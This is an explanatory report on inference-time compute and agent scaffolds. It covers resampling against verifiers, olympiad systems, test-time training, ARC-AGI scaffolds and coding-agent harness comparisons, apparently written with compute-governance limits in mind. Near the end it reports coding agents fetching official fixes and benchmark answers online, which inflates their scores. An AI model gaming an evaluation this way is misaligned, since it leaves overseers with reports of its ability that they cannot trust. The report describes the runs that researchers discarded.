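From 5,000 attempts, the verifier would accept about 5 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and the developer would have no way to tell them apart. About 9% of the accepted answers would be right. That share doesn't depend on the number of attempts, so 5 million attempts would give the same result. A verifier that accepted only 0.01% of wrong answers would raise the share to 91%.

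*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested repeated sampling on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The study used each task's original tests as the verifier, then checked whether the accepted programs were correct using extended versions of both sets, which have many more hidden tests. Weaker models more often produced programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones. For some weak models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no amount of resampling against these tests could make them match GPT-4o.

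They also calculated the best number of attempts when a wrong program does harm. When the harm was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best number was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. A model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

The ceiling in these experiments comes from fixed test suites with too few tests, and a developer who cares about one problem can write more. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and the tasks are easy by current standards. But the formula applies to any verifier that accepts some wrong answers. Stroebl and colleagues name proof checkers as the exception, because a proof that passes is certain to be valid. If a checker rejects some valid proofs, the developer only has to generate more candidates.

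### A programming olympiad with 5,000 attempts

The 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, had six problems worth 100 points each, split into 39 subtasks. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, generated up to 5,000 programs for each subtask with each of four open models: gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b, an updated DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Even with unlimited submissions, only gpt-oss-120b could reach a gold-medal score. The Qwen model beat gpt-oss-20b and R1 when each had few attempts, but it gained less from extra attempts. A developer who plans to sample heavily should therefore not choose a model by its score on a few attempts.

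Contestants may submit only 50 programs per problem, so the researchers needed a way to choose from thousands:

1. The model wrote 100 programs that generate test inputs, and 100 more that check whether an input obeys the rules of the subtask. An input counted as valid if at least 75% of the checkers approved it.
2. The software ran every candidate on 100 valid inputs and grouped together the candidates whose outputs were identical.
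3. The candidate with the longest reasoning represented its group in ten matches against randomly chosen rivals. The model judged each match, and the software ranked the groups by wins.
4. The software submitted programs from the top groups in turn, beginning with the last and usually hardest subtask, and moved on once a subtask had full marks.

Running the candidates only grouped them by behaviour, and the model then had to judge between the groups without being told which outputs were right. This method scored 446.75 points with 5,000 candidates per subtask, compared with 332.27 with 50. The higher score was enough for a gold medal and ten points above the best silver medallist.

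| Way of choosing submissions from the same 5,000 candidates | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning | 277.36 |
| Largest groups first | 299.87 |
| Random choice | 300.10 |
| Majority vote on outputs | 314.22 |
| Tournament, with a random member to represent each group | 406.49 |
| Tournament, with the longest reasoning to represent each group | 446.75 |

The simple methods performed worse with 5,000 candidates than the full method did with 50. Majority voting barely beat random choice because correct programs are rare on problems this hard, so the largest groups of programs are usually wrong.

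The contest also helped the developers by letting them check up to 50 submissions per problem against the official grader, a nearly perfect verifier. Someone looking for a flaw in a program may have the same advantage, since a test shows whether an attack works, but someone who has to act on one answer does not. The score at 5,000 candidates also comes from a single run, and ten points is a small margin.

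Samadi and colleagues report 7.3 billion tokens for the candidates, about 37,000 per program, and another 7.3 billion for the tournament. With 5.1 billion active parameters and two operations per parameter for each token, the inference compute was roughly

2 × (5.1 × 10^9) × (14.6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP

Epoch AI puts the model's training compute at 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, so the whole contest took about 1/33,000 of that. The training estimate is doubtful, but even if it is ten times too high the share is only 1/3,300. (The sum leaves out reading the prompts and the additional work that long texts require.)

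OpenAI's entry that year scored 533.29, which would have placed sixth among the human contestants. Generating a hundred times as many candidates closed a little over half of the gap between 332 and OpenAI's score. OpenAI has not said how much compute its system used or how it chose its answers, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gap comes from a better model.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

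A typical BrowseComp question gives a few clues about something obscure, such as a 1992 video game whose sequels meet several odd conditions. Finding the game may mean going through many candidates, but a few searches can show whether a proposed answer fits. GLM-4.5 made about 75 tool calls on average to find an answer and 18 to check one.

Zeng and colleagues used this difference to decide where to use the extra compute. Budget forcing raised GLM-4.5 from 19% to 27% on a single attempt, but pushing it further eventually made the results worse. Majority voting over 8 attempts reached 35.7%. Going from 8 attempts to 32 raised that to 40.8% and took about 560 more tool calls per question. Keeping the 8 attempts and having the same model check each answer reached 45% with about 100 more calls. The model checked answers with the same search tools, using a prompt to test each answer against the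 clues and give a confidence score.

The strongest version combined longer attempts, 32 attempts per question and repeated checks. At the average rates of tool use, 32 attempts with four checks each come to nearly 5,000 tool calls per question. The table compares this version's accuracy with that of two OpenAI systems that could search the web.

| Test | GLM-4.5, one attempt | GLM-4.5, boosted | OpenAI o3 | OpenAI Deep Research | Calls to find / to check |
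|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 19.0% | 54.0% | 55.0% | 51.5% | 75.3 / 18.0 |
| BrowseComp, Chinese version | 27.0% | 49.0% | 59.0% | 42.9% | 48.3 / 9.0 |
| GAIA, general tasks for assistants | 58.0% | 66.0% | 68.0% | 70.5% | 17.4 / 10.6 |

The gain was much smaller on GAIA, where checking an answer took more than half as many calls as finding one. GLM-4.5 also started from a higher score there, so it had less room to improve.

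On BrowseComp the boosted model was about level with the commercial agents, although with only 100 questions the scores are uncertain by about ten points either way. The comparison also favours the open model. OpenAI had released both of its systems in the first half of 2025, several months before the experiment. The o3 score is for single attempts, and o3 would presumably also have scored higher with 32 attempts and a checker. Zeng and colleagues also tuned the number of tool calls separately for each model and test, which tends to inflate the result.

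### Voting and beam search without a verifier

Many questions have answers that are hard to check, and the gains on these look more modest. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared several methods on eight open models, using over 30 billion tokens. The tests were three sets of AIME mathematics problems and GPQA Diamond, the science questions that also appear in Ruiloba Portilla's analysis. The methods included beam search, majority voting, and voting among only the shortest or only the longest attempts.

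No method was best for every model and test, but majority voting was the most consistent. The paper recommends using it with many samples whenever compute is plentiful. Beam search did worse or about the same as the beam grew. With Qwen3-235B on the 2024 AIME, beam search scored 33.3% and majority voting 83.3%, using a similar number of tokens. This kind of beam search keeps the text to which the model assigns the highest probability, so the result is weak evidence about tree search with a good verifier.

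Longer reasoning helped only some models. On hard problems, Qwen3-32B was right in 45% of attempts that were longer than usual and 22% of shorter ones, while DeepSeek-R1 was right in 48% of long attempts and 61% of short ones. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the cause is the reinforcement learning method used to train R1, which is known to distort the length of a model's reasoning. If so, this is another defect a developer inherits with the weights, like the one the Kimi Team observed.

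These experiments were small in ways that matter for an excluded developer. The main results use eight samples per question, and gpt-oss-120b could write at most 8,000 tokens per attempt, compared with 120,000 in the IOI experiment. Two of the AIME sets have only 15 problems, so one problem changes the score by nearly seven percentage points. The ranking of methods could well change with thousands of samples per question.

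### Mathematical proof in 2026

A proof has no short final answer to compare, so voting doesn't work, and a developer needs some way to judge whole arguments. The model can write its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which software can check every step. This comes close to the perfect verifier that Stroebl and colleagues described, but it certifies only the statement written in Lean, which may differ from the original problem or cover only part of it. *Magenta* (2026) describes a system for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) that therefore adds a final judge after the Lean check. The judge rejects a solution if the formal proof doesn't match the original problem and the informal argument, but there is no formal guarantee that it judges this correctly.

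The other way is to have models judge proofs in ordinary language. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that rewrites an open model's answer as a series of steps and asks models to certify the answer or decline. On AIME 2025, certified answers were right 46 percentage points more often, but the system certified only 21% of attempts. On GPQA, the gain was 31 points and the system certified 35% of attempts.

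Gupta and colleagues compared their verifier with voting, spending the same number of output tokens on repeated answers. Of the 35% of answers with the most agreement, 82.9% were right, compared with 87.6% for the verifier. The difference of 4.8 points has a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so it may be due to chance. Pairs of open models acting as judges agreed with each other barely more than chance would predict.

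*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger project with much better results, which entered NVIDIA's open model Nemotron 3 Ultra in the 2026 olympiad. The model scored 30 out of 42 points, one above the cutoff for a gold medal, without a formal prover, other tools or internet access. NVIDIA has an interest in such results because it sells the chips that heavy inference requires, but the official graders marked the answers.

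The system used three versions of the model: the released one, one with extra fine-tuning on proofs, and one with extra reinforcement learning. For each problem, they wrote 384 proofs in the first round. The two versions with extra training then judged every proof eight times each, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgements gave it full marks. If none passed, the models used the critiques to revise the best attempts, for up to eight rounds. The system chose among the finalists using a separate set of 48 judgements.

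The demand for unanimity follows from the selection formula. Moshkov and colleagues tested different panels on 300 difficult proofs, taking the marks of three closed frontier models as the truth:

| Judges | Full-mark judgements needed | Share of wrong proofs accepted | Share of right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released version | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement-learning version | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
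| Fine-tuned version | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both trained versions | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |

The panel rejected four out of five correct proofs. That was acceptable because a rejected proof stays in the pool and the search continues, whereas accepting a wrong proof ends it. More judges of the same kind would not have removed the remaining errors. In the test, all three versions gave one wrong proof full marks eight times. In the contest, the system's own verifier and the outside models both overrated the solutions to Problems 3 and 6, which the official graders gave one point each.

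The run used 2.31 billion tokens, or about 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP by the same rule as before. A GB200, the NVIDIA chip the team used, could in theory do that much arithmetic in a little over a day, but the run took 4,785 chip-hours. Chips that generate text spend much of their time fetching weights and stored context from memory, so FLOP counts can badly understate the hardware needed. On the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft would leave outside monitored facilities, the same work would take about a month, assuming one GB200 does the work of two and a half H100s. The six submitted proofs needed less than a third of the total.

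Two of the versions had extra training, so the result does not come purely from inference. The fine-tuning processed up to 35 billion tokens. With 55 billion active parameters, the 6 × N × D rule puts that at about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, enough to need approval under MIRI's draft but well below its post-training limit of 10^23. On 30 practice problems worth a maximum of 210 points, the released version working alone scored 162 and the full system 188. Search on unmodified weights therefore accounts for a good part of the performance. However, the base model itself almost certainly took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, since a model with that many active parameters passes this level after about 3 trillion tokens.

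In July 2025, a year before an open model reached gold, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of that year's six olympiad problems. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) gives results for five models on the 2026 problems, using its own marking scheme. Claude Fable 5 completed the whole contest, both in Anthropic's coding agent and in AutoFyn, an agent framework. GLM 5.2, a successor to GLM-4.5, scored 20.7 points in its maker's agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn. None of the weaker models solved Problem 3 in 18 runs, and Nemotron didn't solve it either, even when its search continued after the deadline.

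### Whether sampling only brings out what is already there

Independent attempts from fixed weights all come from the same probability distribution, so repeated sampling cannot find an answer that the model has no chance of writing. In practice, the obstacle is that the chance of a correct answer on each attempt, p, can be very small. An even chance of at least one correct answer takes about 0.69/p attempts, which is 690 if p is one in a thousand and 690 million if p is one in a billion.

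The Nemotron experiments suggest that p drops off steeply on hard problems. With 128 first-round attempts each, the reinforcement-learning version produced accepted proofs for 13 of the 30 practice problems. Doubling the attempts raised that to 14. The fine-tuned version solved five problems that the other had missed, and the doubled attempts recovered only one of them. The problems were within reach of nearly identical weights, but more sampling from the original ones hardly helped. (This is one argument for combining models.)

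Refinement helped far more with the same number of attempts. Used alone and under a stricter acceptance rule, the reinforcement-learning version had 7 accepted proofs after 128 attempts. Another 128 attempts that revised the earlier proofs raised this to 12, and after eight rounds it had 23. The released version went from 5 to 23. When the model is given an earlier proof and a critique of it, it can become fairly likely to write a correct answer that it would almost never produce from scratch.

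Calling this "what the model can already do" is defensible because the weights never changed, but it offers little reassurance about developers barred from frontier training. They get the same proof or program whether or not the ability is new. Problem 3 is better evidence of a limit, because refinement failed on it too.

### Updating the weights on a single problem

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) introduces TTT-Discover, a method that lets a model learn from its attempts at a single problem. It generates 512 solutions with gpt-oss-120b, scores them, and adjusts a small set of added weights to make solutions like the best ones more likely. It repeats this 50 times, restarting many attempts from good earlier solutions. Because the developer needs only one excellent solution and can discard the adjusted model afterwards, TTT-Discover prioritizes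 the highest scores rather than the average score, as ordinary reinforcement learning does.

A run makes 25,600 attempts and costs around $500. As a baseline, Yuksekgonul and colleagues took the best of 25,600 attempts from the frozen model.

| Problem | Best human result | Best of 25,600, frozen weights | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem, upper bound (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
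| First autocorrelation inequality, upper bound (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| TriMul, a routine for graphics chips, on an H100 (microseconds, lower is better) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |

On the Erdős problem, plain sampling alone beat both the human record and the 0.380924 achieved by AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses closed Gemini models to improve programs step by step. On TriMul, plain sampling fell far short of the best human program, which TTT-Discover beat. Changing the weights doesn't explain all of that difference. TTT-Discover could also build on its earlier solutions, while the frozen model started from scratch each time, and the weight updates took extra compute.

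The method did not always set a record. On a second autocorrelation inequality it fell short of AlphaEvolve, and on another chip routine it was no better than the best human entry. It also needs a score that can improve gradually, such as a running time or a numerical bound, because the model has nothing to learn from if every attempt simply fails. The score must also measure what the developer wants. The organisers of the TriMul competition confirmed that the winning program met their rules, but warned that its low-precision numbers could cause instability in full workloads.

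TTT-Discover counts as training under MIRI's draft, but it uses far less compute than the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft would require approval. At about 19,000 tokens per attempt, a run processes some 490 million tokens. Generating them and training on them takes roughly 2 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/500 of the threshold, so a developer could run TTT-Discover on hundreds of separate problems before the total reached it.

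## Experiments with tools and agent scaffolds on weak and strong models

In most of the experiments so far, researchers asked a model for an answer and then checked it. A lot of useful work takes many steps. For example, someone repairing a large program has to read files, run the code, see what breaks and try again. A language model can only produce text, so it needs a scaffold, which is ordinary software that turns the text into actions (many recent papers call it a harness). Anyone can download several good scaffolds, so an excluded developer can use much the same ones as everyone else. Whether this helps the developer catch up depends on how much a scaffold adds to a weaker open model compared with a stronger closed one.

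### How a scaffold works

*MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a scaffold as three procedures: C selects the text that the model sees, U carries out the model's chosen action and records the result, and T decides when to stop. If sₜ is the state of the task at step t, each round runs

cₜ = C(sₜ)

aₜ ~ π(· | cₜ)

(oₜ, sₜ₊₁) ~ U(· | sₜ, aₜ)

Here cₜ is the context, π is the model's probability distribution over responses, aₜ is the action and oₜ is the result of that action. Only the middle line depends on the model's weights, so a developer can change everything else without training.

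Suppose the task is to repair a bug:

1. The scaffold sends the model the bug report and a description of the tools it may call.
2. The model replies with a tool call, such as a command that searches the project for a function.
3. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the conversation.
4. The model reads the output, edits a file and asks for the tests to run.
5. If a test fails, the error message goes back to the model, which tries again until it submits a repair or reaches a limit.

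An error message is valuable because it comes from outside the model. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times across nine benchmarks. On the three benchmarks where they studied how agents check their work, agents that checked their results with tools, for instance by writing tests, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. Some of that difference may arise because easy tasks are also easy to check.

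No information carries over between calls to the model except what the scaffold puts back into the context, which has a maximum length. On a long task, the scaffold can drop the oldest messages, which loses information, or have the model summarise them (compaction). It can also let the model keep notes in files. The simplest scaffolds do none of this, so an attempt ends when the context is full.

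Some scaffolds also use sub-agents. The main agent hands part of the job to another run of the model, which starts with an empty context and returns a short report. This keeps the main conversation short, but the main agent may miss whatever the report leaves out.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, added components one at a time to a minimal agent scaffold and tested them on ProgramBench, which requires an agent to write a whole software project. The most reliable gains came from dedicated tools for reading and editing files and from sub-agents designed for the task. Compaction and general-purpose sub-agents could make results worse. With all the components together, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max gained 7.4 percentage points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 6.2.

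### An evolutionary scaffold on three models

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of input and output grids, and the solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* describes a scaffold from early 2026 that has a model write the rule as a Python program and improve it through a process based on natural selection. Imbue, which makes software for checking the work of coding agents, ran the scaffold with identical settings on a weak, a mid-level and a strong model.

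The scaffold keeps a population of programs for each puzzle, beginning with one that returns the input grid unchanged. It then repeats these steps:

1. The software picks a parent program at random, with better odds for programs that score well.
2. The model sees the puzzle, the parent's code and the cells that the parent got wrong. It describes the rule in words and then writes a changed program, called a mutation. The prompt sometimes asks for a small correction and sometimes for a completely different reading of the puzzle.
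3. In a quarter of cases the model instead gets three parents and combines their ideas, which is called crossover.
4. The software runs the new program and discards it if it changes none of the outputs. Otherwise it scores the program and adds it to the population.

The loop stops when two programs pass a target score, or after 16 rounds. Imbue calculates the score as

fitness = 0.90 × correctness + 0.07 × transfer + 0.03 × simplicity

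Correctness is measured on the example pairs, with partial credit for each correct cell. The other two terms, transfer and simplicity, are included because many programs can fit all the examples and still fail on the new input. In one puzzle, the dividing line is red in every example but yellow or green in the new inputs, so a program that looks for red will fail. For the transfer term, a model judges whether the program will work on the new inputs. The simplicity term favours short programs with few fixed numbers and colours.

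| Model | Score alone | Score with the scaffold | Cost per puzzle | Increase in the odds of success | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.1% | 34.0% | $2.67 | 3.7 times | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0% | 61.4% | $2.42 | 3.1 times | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.1% | 95.1% | $8.71 | 2.6 times | 59% |

Which model gained most depends on the measure. Kimi K2.5 nearly tripled its score, which Gemini 3.1 Pro could not have done because it started at 88%. But the scaffold removed more than half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures and only a quarter of K2.5's. Comparing odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) is fairer because odds treat both ends of the scale alike. By that measure, all three gains were similar in size, though the weakest model gained somewhat more.

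The boosted K2.5 only matched the unboosted Gemini 3 Flash. With the same scaffold, Flash was ahead again, by 27 points. The gap between K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro was 76 points when neither model was boosted and 61 when both were.

Imbue measured these scores itself on the public puzzles, which have published answers and may have been in the training data. It submitted the scaffold for testing on hidden puzzles, but the organisers had suspended such tests. Imbue also gives no score for the same number of independent attempts, so some of the gain may come from making more attempts rather than from evolution. Moonshot has since released a newer open model than K2.5, Kimi K3, so an excluded developer would probably start from a higher score today.

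A gain of this size has some independent support. In *ARC Prize 2025*, a report from the foundation that runs the benchmark, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) call methods of this kind "refinement loops". They verified that one by the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, which multiplies the odds of solving a puzzle by 2.6. The cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31.

Grid puzzles suit this method unusually well because the examples let the software check every program immediately and the puzzles require almost no knowledge. Chollet and colleagues describe a network with only 7 million parameters, trained solely for these puzzles, that scored 8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 12.1% for K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters. They say a refinement loop works only if the model already knows enough about the subject. An excluded developer can't assume its model does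 in fields that require more knowledge.

### Memory and the strongest model

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number people needed. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for OpenAI's strongest model in two scaffolds. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts the conversation when it grows long.

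| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

Astra's best score was 99.9% when its reasoning was preserved and 62.7% when it wasn't. At low effort, the gap was more than 80 points. With preserved reasoning, Astra hardly needed extra effort and cost less at every effort setting. Otherwise, the model had to reconstruct its understanding of the game from its notes at each move.

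OpenAI had found the same problem two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the output to about a sixth. Sol gained 25 points on the public games, and Astra gained 37 on the hidden games. These gains are only loosely comparable because the games differ, but they are no evidence that scaffolds matter less as models improve.

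The 37-point gap between Astra's two results may come more from the Standard harness holding Astra back than from the other harness helping it, because OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view. A developer who runs an open model could easily copy the software, since they can see all of the model's reasoning and put it back into the context, and compaction takes little more than a prompt. They could not as easily copy the training that taught Astra to use its memory so well. Neither ARC Prize nor OpenAI tried the two settings on an open model in these experiments.

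### Elaborate scaffolds against simple ones

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether commercial coding agents, which companies have spent years developing, do much better than simple loops. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing, based on how long a skilled person would need. It usually relies on two scaffolds of its own. ReAct is a plain loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, an adviser suggests a strategy before each step, several copies of the model propose actions, other copies rate them, and only the best-rated action is carried out.

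METR compared ReAct with Anthropic's Claude Code on Claude Opus 4.5, and Triframe with OpenAI's Codex on GPT-5. When it resampled its results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. METR acknowledges that its versions of Claude Code and Codex were somewhat unpolished, and that people normally use these products interactively rather than leaving them to run alone for hours.

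Liu and Han (2026) made a larger comparison in *What Does a Harness Buy?* They ran seven models in Claude Code, in the open-source OpenCode, and in mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in public software projects. They repeated many runs unchanged because an agent's results vary from one run to the next. The table shows how many of the 45 hardest tasks five of the models solved in each run.

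| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |
| HY4-Preview | 23, 24 | 26, 24 | 21, 24 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22, 19 | 20, 18 | 18, 18 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 15, 13 | 11, 11 |

Changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of these tasks, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. Changing the model altered 26%. Opus 5.5 solved 36 tasks in its worst run, while the best run by any other model solved 27, so no choice among these scaffolds came close to making up for a weaker model.

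There were exceptions. On the larger set of easier tasks, OpenCode did 8 to 9 points worse than the other two scaffolds with the open model Qwen3.8-27B, probably because it doesn't ask the model to continue when a response reaches the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent. A developer would have to test scaffolds on its own model to find such cases. The choice also affects cost, because Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest but did not solve detectably more tasks. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) likewise found differences of at most 8 points in success rate but up to fortyfold in token use.

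Other evidence points to larger effects from scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 33.9% with mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% with Codex on a public leaderboard for command-line tasks. Hu and colleagues report that one model's scores on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard varied by 19.4 points across scaffolds, nearly as much as the 22.8 points between Claude models in one scaffold. They also cite Epoch AI's view that a good scaffold can improve performance by about 20%. But different teams submit leaderboard entries with different settings, often after a single run. Liu and Han's design is better suited to isolating the scaffold's effect, at least for repairing bugs.

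These studies mostly compare working scaffolds with each other, and all of the scaffolds include the basic loop, so the results are consistent with a large gain from having tools at all, such as K2.5's 20-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam. For bug repair, most of the benefit seems to come from the loop and the command line, which an excluded developer can set up in an afternoon.

Gains from tools can also be partly illusory, because agents sometimes find a benchmark's answers online, which they could not do for a new problem. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents had internet access, and in 71% of attempts with the DeepSeek and Qwen models they fetched the official fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent looked up the benchmark's answers online.

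### Whether weak models gain more than strong ones

In bug repair, scaffolds partly make up for what a weaker model lacks, which could help excluded developers catch up. Hu and colleagues found on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard that one elaborate scaffold beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by only 5.5 with a stronger model. In their own experiments with ten open Qwen and DeepSeek models, run with step-by-step reasoning switched off, stronger models also gained less.

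The pattern reversed on more open-ended work, where the agent had to build a whole program or work out its own approach to a project. Only the more capable models could reliably use the complex scaffold. A scaffold can supply the fairly fixed routine that bug repair follows, but in an open-ended task the model itself has to decide what to delegate and which results to trust. A complex scaffold may therefore just give a weak model more chances to make mistakes.

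*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested a preregistered prediction that stronger models would be less sensitive to their scaffold. It ran five closed models on research-style questions with ReAct and two scaffolds that plan first. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7, larger than for the two smaller Claude models, so the prediction failed. The gap was 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5, which suggests that model family matters more than strength. But the 28-point figure excludes attempts affected by a software fault, and counting those as failures halves the gap. ReAct also had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, which may account for part of the gap.

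Two studies of office work differ on whether weaker or stronger models are more sensitive to the choice of scaffold. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds and found that the scores of higher-scoring models generally varied less. The best and worst scaffolds were 5 to 9.5 points apart for nine models, and 39 points apart for Qwen3.8-27B, which broke down in two scaffolds. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), the strong model varied more. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, while the open model GLM-5.1 scored between 78.1% and 79.0% in all four scaffolds.

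Training may explain some of these differences. Liu and Han cite research in which models fine-tuned on the records of one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when moved to another. Opus 4.8 did best in its own maker's product and worst in a rival's. A large spread can therefore mean that one scaffold suits the model so badly that no sensible developer would use it.

The most important comparison for an excluded developer is between models that are each in their best scaffold. On Yao and colleagues' general tasks, the open model GLM-5.3 scored 70.3 in its best scaffold and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.1. In their median scaffolds, they scored 68.0 and 71.2. Choosing the best of seven scaffolds added about two points to each model and barely changed the gap, so it does not explain why the open model came so close. OpenAI has since released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra.

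### When a new model arrives

A scaffold built for one model can hold back a later one. In CORE-Bench Hard, agents must reproduce the results of scientific papers from their published code. In 2025 Kapoor and colleagues found that CORE-Agent, a scaffold designed for this benchmark, beat their general-purpose scaffold in 9 of 12 comparisons. The leaderboard's page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* shows the same order, with 42.2% for CORE-Agent and 33.3% for the general scaffold. But the same model scored 77.8% with Claude Code, according to the leaderboard's page for *Claude Code*. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the researcher Nicholas Carlini submitted this combination. The organisers then corrected some grading errors, which raised the score further, and declared the benchmark solved.

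Claude Code had no such effect on older models. It scored 62.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 46.7% with Sonnet 4 and 42.2% with Opus 4.1, so someone who had only Opus 4.1 would have solved fewer than half the tasks even with the winning scaffold.

On ARC-AGI-2, newer models matched and then passed the score of a model with a scaffold within months. Poetiq's scaffold brought Gemini 3 Pro to 54% in late 2025, and by the beginning of 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 54.2%, according to Imbue. Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored 88.1% on the public puzzles without a scaffold. Chollet and colleagues expect companies to build the general improvements into their commercial systems, where users get them without seeing how they work. Excluded developers would then have to rediscover those improvements. Scaffolds for particular tasks should stay useful for longer, and Imbue's still improved Gemini 3.1 Pro's score.

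A scaffold remains just as useful with the model it was built for, so developers who are left with the same weights for years keep the whole gain. But they can't count on that gain growing. Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5's scores on the 45 hardest tasks differed by at most one task between a year-old release of Claude Code and the current one. They also cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold, which found no significant improvement in a fixed model's score, while token use nearly doubled. Lifland and colleagues estimated that all boosts combined grow about tenfold a year in compute-equivalent gain, but scaffolds for bug repair show no sign of such growth.

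Automatic search might find designs that people have missed. *ShinkaEvolve*, from the research company Sakana AI, describes an evolutionary system that designed a scaffold for AIME mathematics problems in 75 rounds. In the scaffold, several expert roles propose solutions, other roles criticise them, and a final stage combines the results. The company reports that the design also worked on problems from other years and with other models. If that holds more widely, an excluded developer could produce a new scaffold for each open model at little cost, provided that attempts at the task can be scored.

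### Work without automatic feedback

Imbue's *LLM-based Evolution as a Universal Optimizer* says its method suits any problem where a model can understand and modify a solution and the solution can be scored at least approximately. Sakana AI leaves tasks without a clear measure of success to future work. For such tasks, the scaffold can ask a model to judge the attempts, but model judges make errors. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), summarising earlier research, says that models can improve by reflecting on feedback, but that self-correction without outside feedback is unreliable.

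In Yao and colleagues' office tasks, a hidden program marks the finished files, and the agent never sees the marks. On the general tasks, about half of the attempts earned at least 80% of the credit, but only 26% were completely right. In one task, participants had sent in a revised résumé and a declaration that was still valid. One agent downloaded only the résumé, recorded the declaration as missing and sent an unnecessary reminder. It then checked the files it had downloaded and found nothing wrong, because the declaration was not among them. In software repair, a failing test would often have exposed a mistake like that.

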